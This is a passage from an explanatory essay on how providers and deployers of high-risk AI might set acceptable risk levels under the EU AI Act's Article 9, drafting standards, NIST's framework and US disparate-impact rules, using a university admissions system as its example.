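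The assessor considers proportionality in the narrow sense only after this. The EDPS advises lawmakers to assess how important the aim is and how effectively the measure serves it, then how deeply and widely the measure interferes with rights, and then whether the two are in fair balance. If they are not, lawmakers can add safeguards, such as letting applicants opt out, and repeat the assessment.

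Absolute rights are not open to balancing. The EDPS adds that when a breach of privacy also involves an absolute right, such as the right not to suffer torture, neither right can be balanced. The second premise of the argument against weighing is therefore true of absolute rights and of the essence of qualified rights, but EU law rejects it for the rest of a qualified right.

The last step is hard to describe as a technical exercise. The EDPS quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice, who wrote in an opinion on the mass storage of communications data that proportionality opens a debate about "what kind of society we wish to live in". An engineer can supply evidence for that debate, but a court gives public reasons for its decision, which the losing side can usually challenge.

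### Alexy's formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to show that this kind of balancing has a rational structure. He expressed it as a ratio, the weight formula, which compares the right that a measure limits with the right or interest that it serves:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The terms above the line describe the right that the measure limits. I₁ is how serious the interference is, A₁ is how important the right is in the abstract, and R₁ is how reliable the assumptions about the interference are. The terms below the line describe the competing aim in the same way, except that I₂ is how much achieving that aim matters in this case. If W is greater than 1, the right prevails, and if it is less than 1, the competing aim does.

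Alexy grades seriousness and abstract weight as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Reliability is 1 if an assumption is certain or well established, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. The numbers double at each step because Alexy thinks interference with a right becomes increasingly hard to justify as it becomes more serious.

In a hypothetical version of the earlier depression example, trials have shown that no milder measure reaches the applicants who need help. The assessor rates the interference with privacy as serious, but can't establish whether staff outside the support team can read the guesses about depression. The health benefit is moderate and well established.

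| | Privacy | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness or importance in this case | 4 | 2 |
| Abstract weight | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability | ½ | 1 |
| Product | 4 | 4 |

W is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a tie. Ties are common on such a coarse scale. About 19% of the ways to fill in the six terms (141 of 729) produce a tie.

Alexy uses a German case to illustrate a tie between competing interests. A satirical magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression. It overturned the award for "born murderer" but let it stand for "cripple", which it considered a serious injury to the officer. On Alexy's reading, the interests were equally strong for the second insult, so the Constitutional Court had no ground for overruling the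 lower court.

When the two sides weigh equally, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature or other authority whose decision the court is reviewing. That makes sense where lawmakers are elected, but a company that applied the same rule to its own product would decide every tie in its own favor.

Another problem is that the reliability term counts missing evidence about the interference against the applicants, although the company and the university control that evidence. If the assessor confirms that other staff can read the guesses, R₁ rises from ½ to 1, W becomes 2 and privacy prevails. If the evidence about access gets weaker, R₁ falls to ¼, W becomes ½ and the university may go ahead. However, Alexy adds a rule that a more serious interference requires more certainty about the assumptions behind it. A risk assessor could apply this rule by refusing to lower R₁ for facts that the company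 could have checked.

### The test inside a risk assessment

Some legal scholars want providers and deployers to do this weighing themselves. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Novelli and colleagues argue that the AI Act partly settles the balance in advance by classifying systems based on their intended use, which can make the rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. They propose assessing particular scenarios instead, with a model adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

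The IPCC's model breaks a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For the admissions system, the hazard could be training data from years when staff undervalued group B. The applicants' right to equal treatment is exposed, group B's history makes its members vulnerable, and the response is whatever the company does to detect and correct bias. The assessor uses these factors to estimate the risk before weighing it against the system's benefits. The conclusion may depend on whether the university uses the scores to reject applicants or to decide which applications staff should read twice.

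*Foundations for Risk Assessment*, which Novelli co-wrote, recommends "definitional" balancing, in which the decision-maker resolves a conflict between rights and also states a rule for similar future cases. Such a rule is close to a risk acceptability criterion, because the company would know before the next assessment which reasons can justify which interferences. The rule is "defeasible", meaning new information can overturn its result. For example, if an audit later finds bias against group B, the justification for using the system lapses.

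The chapter also offers a score for each scenario. The assessor lists the rights in order of priority and notes which ones the system promotes or demotes. A right in position x on a list of y rights is worth y ÷ x points. The assessor adds the points for the rights that prevail in the scenario and subtracts the points for those the system demotes.

The chapter's own example shows how odd the results can be. During a lethal pandemic, a developer trains an AI system on clinical data without the patients' consent. Privacy is first on the list of rights and public health is second. The system demotes privacy, so public health prevails under the reasoning rules, yet the score is 2 ÷ 2 − 2 ÷ 1 = −1. A negative score doesn't forbid the system, since the formula only compares sets of possible uses. But adding a third right to the bottom of the list would change the score even if the system had no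 effect on that right. The points are based on a ranking, which doesn't show how much more one right matters than the next.

Alexy's formula is also sensitive to the choice of numbers. If the assessor keeps the same judgements about the guesses, including a reliability of ½ for privacy, the scale alone can decide the case:

| Light, moderate, serious | Privacy | Health | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
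| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × 2 × ½ = 4 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × 2 × ½ = 3 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | Health prevails |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 × 3 × ½ = 13.5 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | Privacy prevails |

Critics have long suspected that balancing hides moral choices. Jürgen Habermas objected that courts have no rational standards for weighing rights, so they rely on custom or arbitrary preference. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that the language of weight and measurement lets judges avoid the moral argument a case requires.

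Alexy answers that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument. A 4 stands for the statement "this interference is serious", which a judge has to defend with reasons, and people can argue rationally about such statements. This is a good defence of the formula in a courtroom, where the reasons come first and the numbers are optional, but a weaker one for a compliance form, where a company may enter a 4, a 2 and a ½ and keep only the result. The company could instead leave out the arithmetic and record why it considers the interference serious, what evidence it lacks and why no milder measure would work, so that an applicant from group B could dispute each reason.

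## What do laws and standards now require of AI providers?

From 2 December 2027, Article 9 of the AI Act will require the company behind the admissions system to decide which risks to applicants are acceptable, even if philosophers still disagree about how to weigh rights. The Act contains no number or formula for that decision, and the European standard meant to help providers make it is still a draft.

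### Two tests in one paragraph

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Once the system is in use, the provider must compare the assessment with what actually happens.

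Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures that leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. They must then add other controls where appropriate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. ISO 14971 uses much the same order for medical devices.

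A system has to meet the company's risk criterion, and the company also has to reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible. Suppose the criterion allows 20 wrongful rejections a year and the system makes 15. If the engineers know how to retrain the model so that it makes only 5, the company has to do it, even though 15 was within the limit. If instead no known technique gets the number below 40, the system fails the criterion and the company can't put it on the market as it stands.

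The overall judgement protects people from a product with many small dangers, such as the pump that could kill a patient in 12 different ways. The pump's engineers could add up the risks of death, but the admissions company would have to reach a single verdict on biased rankings, secret profiles and steered course choices, and Article 9 contains no rule for combining them. It also doesn't specify who makes the judgement. In practice the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can later disagree.

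Article 9's rules on testing are the closest it comes to requiring numbers. Providers must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The company chooses the threshold itself, but it can't run the test first and then pick an error rate that the system happens to meet. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which matters here because many applicants are 17.

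### How the wording changed

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared the competing versions of Article 9 before lawmakers settled on a final text. The Commission's 2021 proposal took the phrase "as far as possible" from the rules on medical devices. In 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed wording that referred several times to what is reasonable or proportionate. The final Act kept only some of that wording.

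| In Article 9 | Commission (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce a risk | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| The residual risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| The system's benefits | No mention | Providers weigh safety measures against them | No mention |
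| Experts and outside stakeholders | No mention | Providers involve them when relevant | No mention, but a recital covers them |

The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to limit Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this might be too narrow, and it could have excluded rare but grave violations. The final Act instead covers reasonably foreseeable risks, as Parliament had proposed. However, lawmakers kept another of the Council's limits, so Article 9 applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

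Omitting "reasonably" before "judged" probably changes little, because a company could hardly defend a judgement it admitted was unreasonable. Omitting the reference to benefits matters more. The pump company could accept a risk because the pump relieved pain, and ISO's standard explained how to make that argument. Article 9 does not provide for this argument, but it does not prohibit it either.

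Parliament's reference to outsiders moved to a recital, which explains the law but does not bind anyone by itself. The recital advises providers to document and explain their choices and, when relevant, to involve experts and external stakeholders. The admissions company could therefore probably comply with Article 9 without speaking to any applicants.

### Where should a provider stop?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino used evidence from medical devices to argue that requiring risks to be reduced "as far as possible" was unworkable. In 2010 the European Commission objected to ISO 14971 because the standard treated the phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows manufacturers to consider cost. The 2012 European edition therefore required manufacturers to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices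 then reported that it was unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk and start selling. One trade press article advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

This history is good evidence that a company will keep considering costs when the law forbids it, and that regulators may then never see the calculation. It does not show that devices became less safe, or that manufacturers stopped selling them. Manufacturers treated the state of the art as the point where they could stop reducing risk, because certifiers accepted state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible.

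Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider that solution close to circular. A standard is supposed to reflect the state of the art, but people also look to standards to find out what the state of the art is. If "state of the art" just means good industry practice, smaller companies will copy the largest ones. They note that in January 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. Such a commercial decision could lower the legal standard for everybody else.

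### Borrowing from negligence law

The paper proposes reasonableness as a better standard and defines it using the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Common-law courts consider how likely and how severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much those precautions would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. Judges rarely quantify these factors and instead look for an obvious disproportion between the risk and the precaution. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but would leave cars with little use.

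Reasonableness can also lead to a stricter result, because a system may still be too dangerous for the benefits it brings even after the provider has reduced the risk as far as it can.

One objection is that a software company, unlike a judge, has no constitutional authority to weigh other people's interests, and it saves money whenever it resolves a doubt in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this seriously. They would make the weighing more cautious by adopting ALARP, with its test of gross disproportion, and would have regulators and affected people help decide what is reasonable. They suggested ALARP to the negotiators as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and Parliament's.

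According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, Jonas Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) explains what each paragraph of Article 9 does, supplies working definitions for terms that the draft left undefined, and suggests extending the duty to organisational risk management. This helps a company work out which steps to take, but it doesn't help much in deciding when to stop, because a company can understand every term in Article 9 and still not know how much bias it may leave in the ranking.

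ALARP answers that question for physical harm, but using it requires a value for the harm that a precaution prevents. Suppose retraining the admissions model every year would cost €50,000 and prevent 20 wrongful rejections, which is €2,500 per rejection. If the company values a wrongful rejection at €1,000, the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. Under HSE's rules of thumb for risks to the public, the company could refuse to retrain the model if the limit was 2 times the benefit, but not if it was 10 times. The company would have to make up the €1,000 figure, whereas HSE could take its value for a death from the transport department.

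The courts' proportionality test needs no such figure to reject a practice when a milder measure would have been enough.

### Is the final Act ALARP under another name?

The final Act can arguably be read as requiring ALARP, although lawmakers did not use the phrase. On this reading, the Act's categories match HSE's regions. Article 5 bans uses with intolerable risks, and minimal-risk systems are broadly acceptable. High-risk systems are in between, and their providers must reduce each risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. The remaining risk can be "judged to be acceptable" only if the provider can give good reasons for not reducing it further.

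The Act's categories match HSE's regions only loosely, because the categories depend mainly on what a system is for, while the regions depend on the size of the risk to an individual.

Article 9's wording also counts against this reading. It does not mention gross disproportion, and "technically feasible" most naturally refers to what engineers can do, whatever the cost. In 2023, Fraser and Bello y Villarino already thought Parliament's phrase would be workable only if the references to reasonableness elsewhere in Article 9 softened it. Lawmakers then removed some of those references.

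A provider could still rely on the limit that lawmakers took from the Council, under which Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce. But then a risk of discrimination that was too expensive to reasonably reduce would fall outside Article 9, and the provider would not even have to judge whether it was acceptable. ALARP has no such gap in HSE's framework, because a risk in the upper region is unacceptable however expensive it is to reduce.

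A more modest version of the ALARP reading is easier to defend. Article 9 requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and an appropriate balance in implementing them, and EU law in general requires burdens to be proportionate. A company that can choose between two equally effective ways of removing a bias may surely choose the cheaper one. It would have a much weaker case for leaving the bias in place just because both were expensive.

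The argument about usefulness has held up better than the argument about cost. The EU's device rules define "as far as possible" so that a manufacturer need not make a device work less well. Fraser and Bello y Villarino noticed that the Commission had copied the phrase into its AI proposal without the definition, and the final Act has no equivalent definition either. The admissions company could remove every bias from its ranking by drawing names at random. That is technically feasible, but the university would have no reason to buy the system. Nobody seriously thinks Article 9 requires this, so it must implicitly take some account of usefulness. It is still unclear how far a provider may compromise applicants' rights to keep its system useful.

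### The draft standard

The details should come from prEN 18228, the risk management standard that CEN and CENELEC are drafting. In the sample on iTeh, the committee describes it as based on established principles of risk management for product safety. The draft clearly draws on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It uses that standard's definition of a risk management file and has clauses on a policy from top management, a plan, a hierarchy of controls, the overall residual risk and monitoring after the sale. As in ISO 14971, companies must have "objective criteria" for acceptability but set the acceptable levels themselves.

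The free sample of the draft stops partway through the definitions, and DIN, Germany's standards body, sells the full text from €173.40. The public table of contents shows which topics the draft covers, but not what it requires.

Clause 4.4, on risk acceptability criteria, begins with general requirements, then sets out one process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risks and another for setting the criterion for the overall risk. Updating could cause trouble, because although a company has good reason to revise its criteria when a court rules on a similar system, it may also be tempted to revise them when its own system fails a test. Whether the clause prevents revisions prompted by a failed test will depend on its details.

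ISO 14971 has a separate step for weighing a device's benefits against a risk that the manufacturer can't reduce further. No heading in the European draft mentions benefits. The committee may cover them in the clause on evaluating residual risk, or may have left them out because Article 9 also leaves them out. Whether the draft covers benefits would matter to the admissions company, which would like to argue that 100 wrongful rejections by its system are better than 150 by the university's staff.

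Annex C concerns fundamental rights. It is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The table of contents from DIN divides the annex into these topics:

- who has a legal obligation to respect fundamental rights
- the scope, strength and character of a right
- how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with rights
- how to assess the extent of an interference

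Lawyers normally use "scope" for the situations that a right covers. The company would have to ask, for example, whether the right to education protects an applicant whom the website steers from medicine to food science. "Strength" probably refers to whether a right is absolute or qualified, a distinction the committee also explains in its glossary. The meaning of "character" is less clear from its heading.

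The topic of extent suggests that the committee, like Malgieri and Santos, treats interference as a matter of degree. A provider could then tolerate a slight interference with privacy and reject a deep one. But none of the headings mentions necessity or proportionality. The provider needs to know when to ask whether an interference is justified at all, because severity alone doesn't determine whether it is justified or lawful.

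Annex D covers the evidence for acceptability criteria in about one page. The committee uses a quality management standard's definition of objective evidence, which is data that support "the existence or verity of something". Such evidence can help someone choose a limit by showing that volunteers from group B resent losing five points, that courts have punished similar practices or that rival systems make fewer errors. But it cannot show that 20 wrongful rejections a year are acceptable, because that is not a fact that data could support.

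The glossary also supports one of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's concerns. In a note, the committee equates the state of the art with generally accepted good practice, as ISO does. Few companies have much experience measuring rights violations, so a provider that looks to the rest of the industry may find little to copy.

The definition of a "serious incident" also makes rights an awkward fit for a system built around residual risk. Following the AI Act, the committee lists breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights alongside deaths. If the company accepts a residual risk of 20 discriminatory rejections a year and the system performs exactly as predicted, the company may have 20 serious incidents to report to the authorities each year. A pump manufacturer that accepts a small risk of death is in a similar position, but it doesn't expect deaths every year at a single customer.

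### A standard that is running late

Following prEN 18228 is voluntary, but providers will want to do it because the AI Act presumes that a system complies with the law if it conforms to a harmonised standard. A standard is harmonised once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. prEN 18228 sets no acceptable levels of risk, so a company would gain the presumption mostly by choosing its own criteria in the right way. How much protection applicants get will therefore depend on how far clause 4.4 restricts that choice.

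According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the committee had finished its draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment.

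The enquiry began in May 2026. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without belonging to it. Germany's comment period, for a version in German and English, ended on 11 November 2026. The iTeh catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. In late November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards bodies work, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

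The remaining steps could take about nine months, judging by a related standard. EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, failed its first vote in January 2026, drew 1,288 comments, and became the first harmonised standard under the Act that October. If prEN 18228 took as long from the end of the German enquiry, it would be ready in August 2027, less than four months before the admissions company has to comply. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a draft of the quality management standard on the Greek standards body's website, refers readers to prEN 18228 for more about the scope and strength of rights.

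Lawmakers have already postponed the rules for high-risk AI once, partly because the standards were late. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes university admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The regulation doesn't give providers any further help in choosing their criteria.

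### What the university has to fill in

Article 9 applies to the provider. The university, as deployer, has a separate duty under Article 27 to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and the deployers of certain other systems. (The others are mainly banks that score people's credit and insurers that price life and health cover.)

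On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which follows the structure of Article 27's first paragraph. That paragraph requires the deployer to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
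- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to test the questionnaire on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it, send the results to the market surveillance authority and update their answers when circumstances change. If the university has already answered a question in its data protection impact assessment, it may refer to that document instead of repeating the answer.

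Article 27's list does not require the deployer to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the assessment sets no threshold for passing. The university could write that applicants from group B face a 2.5% risk of wrongful rejection, describe its complaints office and send in the form without deciding whether to tolerate that risk. Other laws, including those against discrimination, might still stop the university from using the system.

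The university may still know things that the provider could not have known, such as whether staff will reread the applications or simply accept the system's ranking. A risk that is acceptable if staff reread them carefully may not be acceptable otherwise. If the provider assumed careful rereading that never happens, the assessment required by Article 27 should reveal this, but the article doesn't require the university to reassess whether the risk is acceptable.

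### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST recognises that laws, industry norms and social expectations can influence this tolerance. It advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring. Otherwise, the organisation decides how much risk to accept and records the decision.

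This definition suits a bank deciding how much of its own money to risk, but it suits the admissions company poorly because the applicants would bear most of the risk that the company was "ready to bear". The European committee avoids this confusion by stating that its draft is not for managing risks to the organisation itself.

The company chooses its own limit under either approach. An American provider that recorded a high tolerance for wrongful rejections could still claim to have followed NIST's framework, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination law. In Europe, a market surveillance authority could find the limit too lenient and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. The authority would first have to decide how many wrongful rejections are too many, and Article 9 gives it no more guidance on that than it gives the company.

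## Can a threshold be set for discrimination?

An authority deciding how many discriminatory rejections are too many could start from an existing threshold. American agencies have compared groups' success rates with a fixed ratio since 1978, and New York City now makes employers publish the comparison for some of their AI hiring tools.

### The four-fifths rule

The ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If the result is below four-fifths, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación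 and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women get through the first round. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just passes, but it would fail if only 39 women got through.

The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The legal test comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with the jobs. The court held that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this "disparate impact".

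The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, lists the steps of such a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

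A ratio below 0.8 helps a worker only with the first step. In the pump company's matrix, it would correspond to a "reduce" cell, where the engineers have to look further, rather than a "reject" cell.

### The rule's standing in 2026

The federal government is now abandoning the rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* presents the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion as carrying out that order. The Office concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of the employers' likely intent. Under the opinion, an employer could defend a practice by showing only that it rationally serves a valid business purpose.

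The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law. The EEOC planned to finish rescinding its part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had issued no final rule when the National Law Review described its agenda. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would change how the EEOC enforces Title VII but not the statute, because the agency can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reporting.

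The change is greater for universities. In July 2026 the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The department now counts a school's policy as discrimination only if the school meant to discriminate, however unequal the policy's effects.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race. This objection applies to any numerical threshold, in any country. The office's example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination, because the department lacked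 strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable.

The admissions company could similarly meet any threshold by adding points to the score of every applicant from group B, without finding out what was wrong with its scores. This is a good reason not to use the ratio as a target, but the company still has reason to calculate it, because it may have no other sign that something is wrong. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law because it makes employers ask whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows thinks this question applies to software as well as to the tests of the 1960s.

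### From 0.76 to 0.88

The four-fifths rule doesn't bind a European university, but the admissions company could adopt it as a risk acceptability criterion. Suppose the system fails the first test. The engineers find that it undervalues some of group B's achievements, retrain it and test it again.

| | Group A (16,000 applicants) | Group B (4,000 applicants) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 4,200 admitted (26.25%) | 800 admitted (20%) | 0.76 |
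| After correction | 4,100 admitted (25.6%) | 900 admitted (22.5%) | 0.88 |
| Equal rates | 4,000 admitted (25%) | 1,000 admitted (25%) | 1 |

The corrected system passes, although group B still gets 100 fewer places than it would at equal rates. The company could have passed by moving only 34 places from group A to group B, which would have brought the ratio to 0.80 and left group B 166 places short.

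Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the remaining gap. The standard error measures how much the gap between two groups' rates typically varies by chance if both groups have the same underlying rate. With an overall success rate of 25%, it is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/16,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

The gap is 3.1 points, about four standard errors. If the groups had equal chances, a gap that large would appear less than once in 10,000 admission rounds.

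A small college can have the opposite problem. Suppose 64 people from group A and 16 from group B apply for 20 places. If the college admits 17 and 3, the ratio of admission rates is 0.71 and the college fails. If it admits 16 and 4, the rates are equal. Giving one place to a different applicant is enough to change the result from a fail to a perfect score, while the large university passes despite a disparity that is almost certainly real.

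The result also depends on whether the assessor counts successes or failures. Before the correction, the system rejected 73.75% of group A and 80% of group B. The lower rate is 0.92 times the higher one, so the uncorrected system would pass a four-fifths test of rejections. A course that admitted 99% of group A and 80% of group B would pass the usual test of admissions with a ratio of 0.81, even though applicants from group B were 20 times as likely to be rejected.

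### One ratio, two explanations

Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on its cause, which the ratio doesn't reveal. One possibility is that the ranking is still biased and wrongly rejects 100 applicants from group B every year. Another is that the groups apply for different courses. Suppose the university fills each course separately, and medicine is much harder to get into than the rest:

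| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 350 of 3,500 (10%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) |
| Other courses | 3,750 of 12,500 (30%) | 750 of 2,500 (30%) |
| Total | 4,100 of 16,000 (25.6%) | 900 of 4,000 (22.5%) |

Both groups have the same success rate in every course. Group B does worse overall only because more of its applicants want to study medicine. The totals are the same as in the corrected system, so the ratio is also 0.88.

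If course choice explains the gap, there may be no bias left in the ranking for the company to accept or reject. Someone might still ask why the university offers so few places in medicine, but retraining the system wouldn't change that. If bias explains the gap, a ratio above 0.8 doesn't justify accepting 100 wrongful rejections a year, especially if the engineers know how to prevent them. Even equal rates within each course wouldn't rule out bias, since the system could mark down some members of group B and favour others.

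### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the city sets no minimum ratio. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, the law imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit reveals a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

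If a tool gives candidates scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can't reliably detect bias, because the groups may differ elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, half of each group could score above the median in the uncorrected admissions system, which would make the ratio a perfect 1. But the university admits only the top quarter, where the ratio is 0.76.

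Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although according to an industry report over 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Companies without a published audit weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit may therefore mean either that the employer has ignored the law or that it has decided the law doesn't apply, and *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its name from this ambiguity.

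Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The true share could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined and the employer had rejected them all, which they recognised was unlikely. The figure was 28% when they instead spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

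A few missing answers can change the result at the university too. If another 400 people applied without stating their ethnic origin, and all were rejected members of group B, the group's success rate would drop from 22.5% to 20.5%, and the corrected system's ratio would be just under 0.80.

Some audits provided no evidence about real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores should differ between groups only by chance, however the tool treats real applicants.

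Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor. City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has since promised to improve, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes it as better funded and more aggressive under a new commissioner. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

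A federal decision could also disrupt the audits. New York takes its race and sex categories from a workforce report that employers file with the federal government, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed to end that report. If it does, the city might need its own list of categories.

### European law asks for reasons

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers education, prohibits indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The directive doesn't specify how large the disadvantage must be.

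*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and of national courts. It concludes that automating the test for discrimination may be impossible, because the law by design has no fixed framework that a developer could build into software. Judges interpret the law in the context of each case.

The university could therefore lose in court over the corrected system, even with a ratio of 0.88. Applicants from group B could present the admission figures as evidence of a disadvantage. The university would then have to justify the ranking under the courts' proportionality test, which would be hard if a less biased version selected equally good students. By contrast, a system with a ratio of 0.76 might be lawful if the whole gap came from requiring mathematics that engineering students need.

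This flexibility suits courts better than it suits providers. A provider has to set its criterion before the assessment, without knowing which comparison a judge will find convincing or how large a gap the judge will tolerate. Wachter and colleagues propose consistent procedures for identifying and assessing automated discrimination, while leaving judges free to interpret the results in context. A provider can similarly use a number to decide when to investigate, then require reasons before it accepts what it finds.

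### Equal rates or equal errors

The four-fifths rule compares how often people in each group are selected. An assessor could instead compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group, and the two tests can conflict.

Suppose a panel could identify every qualified applicant and found 8,500 in group A and 1,500 in group B. The university has 5,000 places, and the system admits only applicants from these 10,000.

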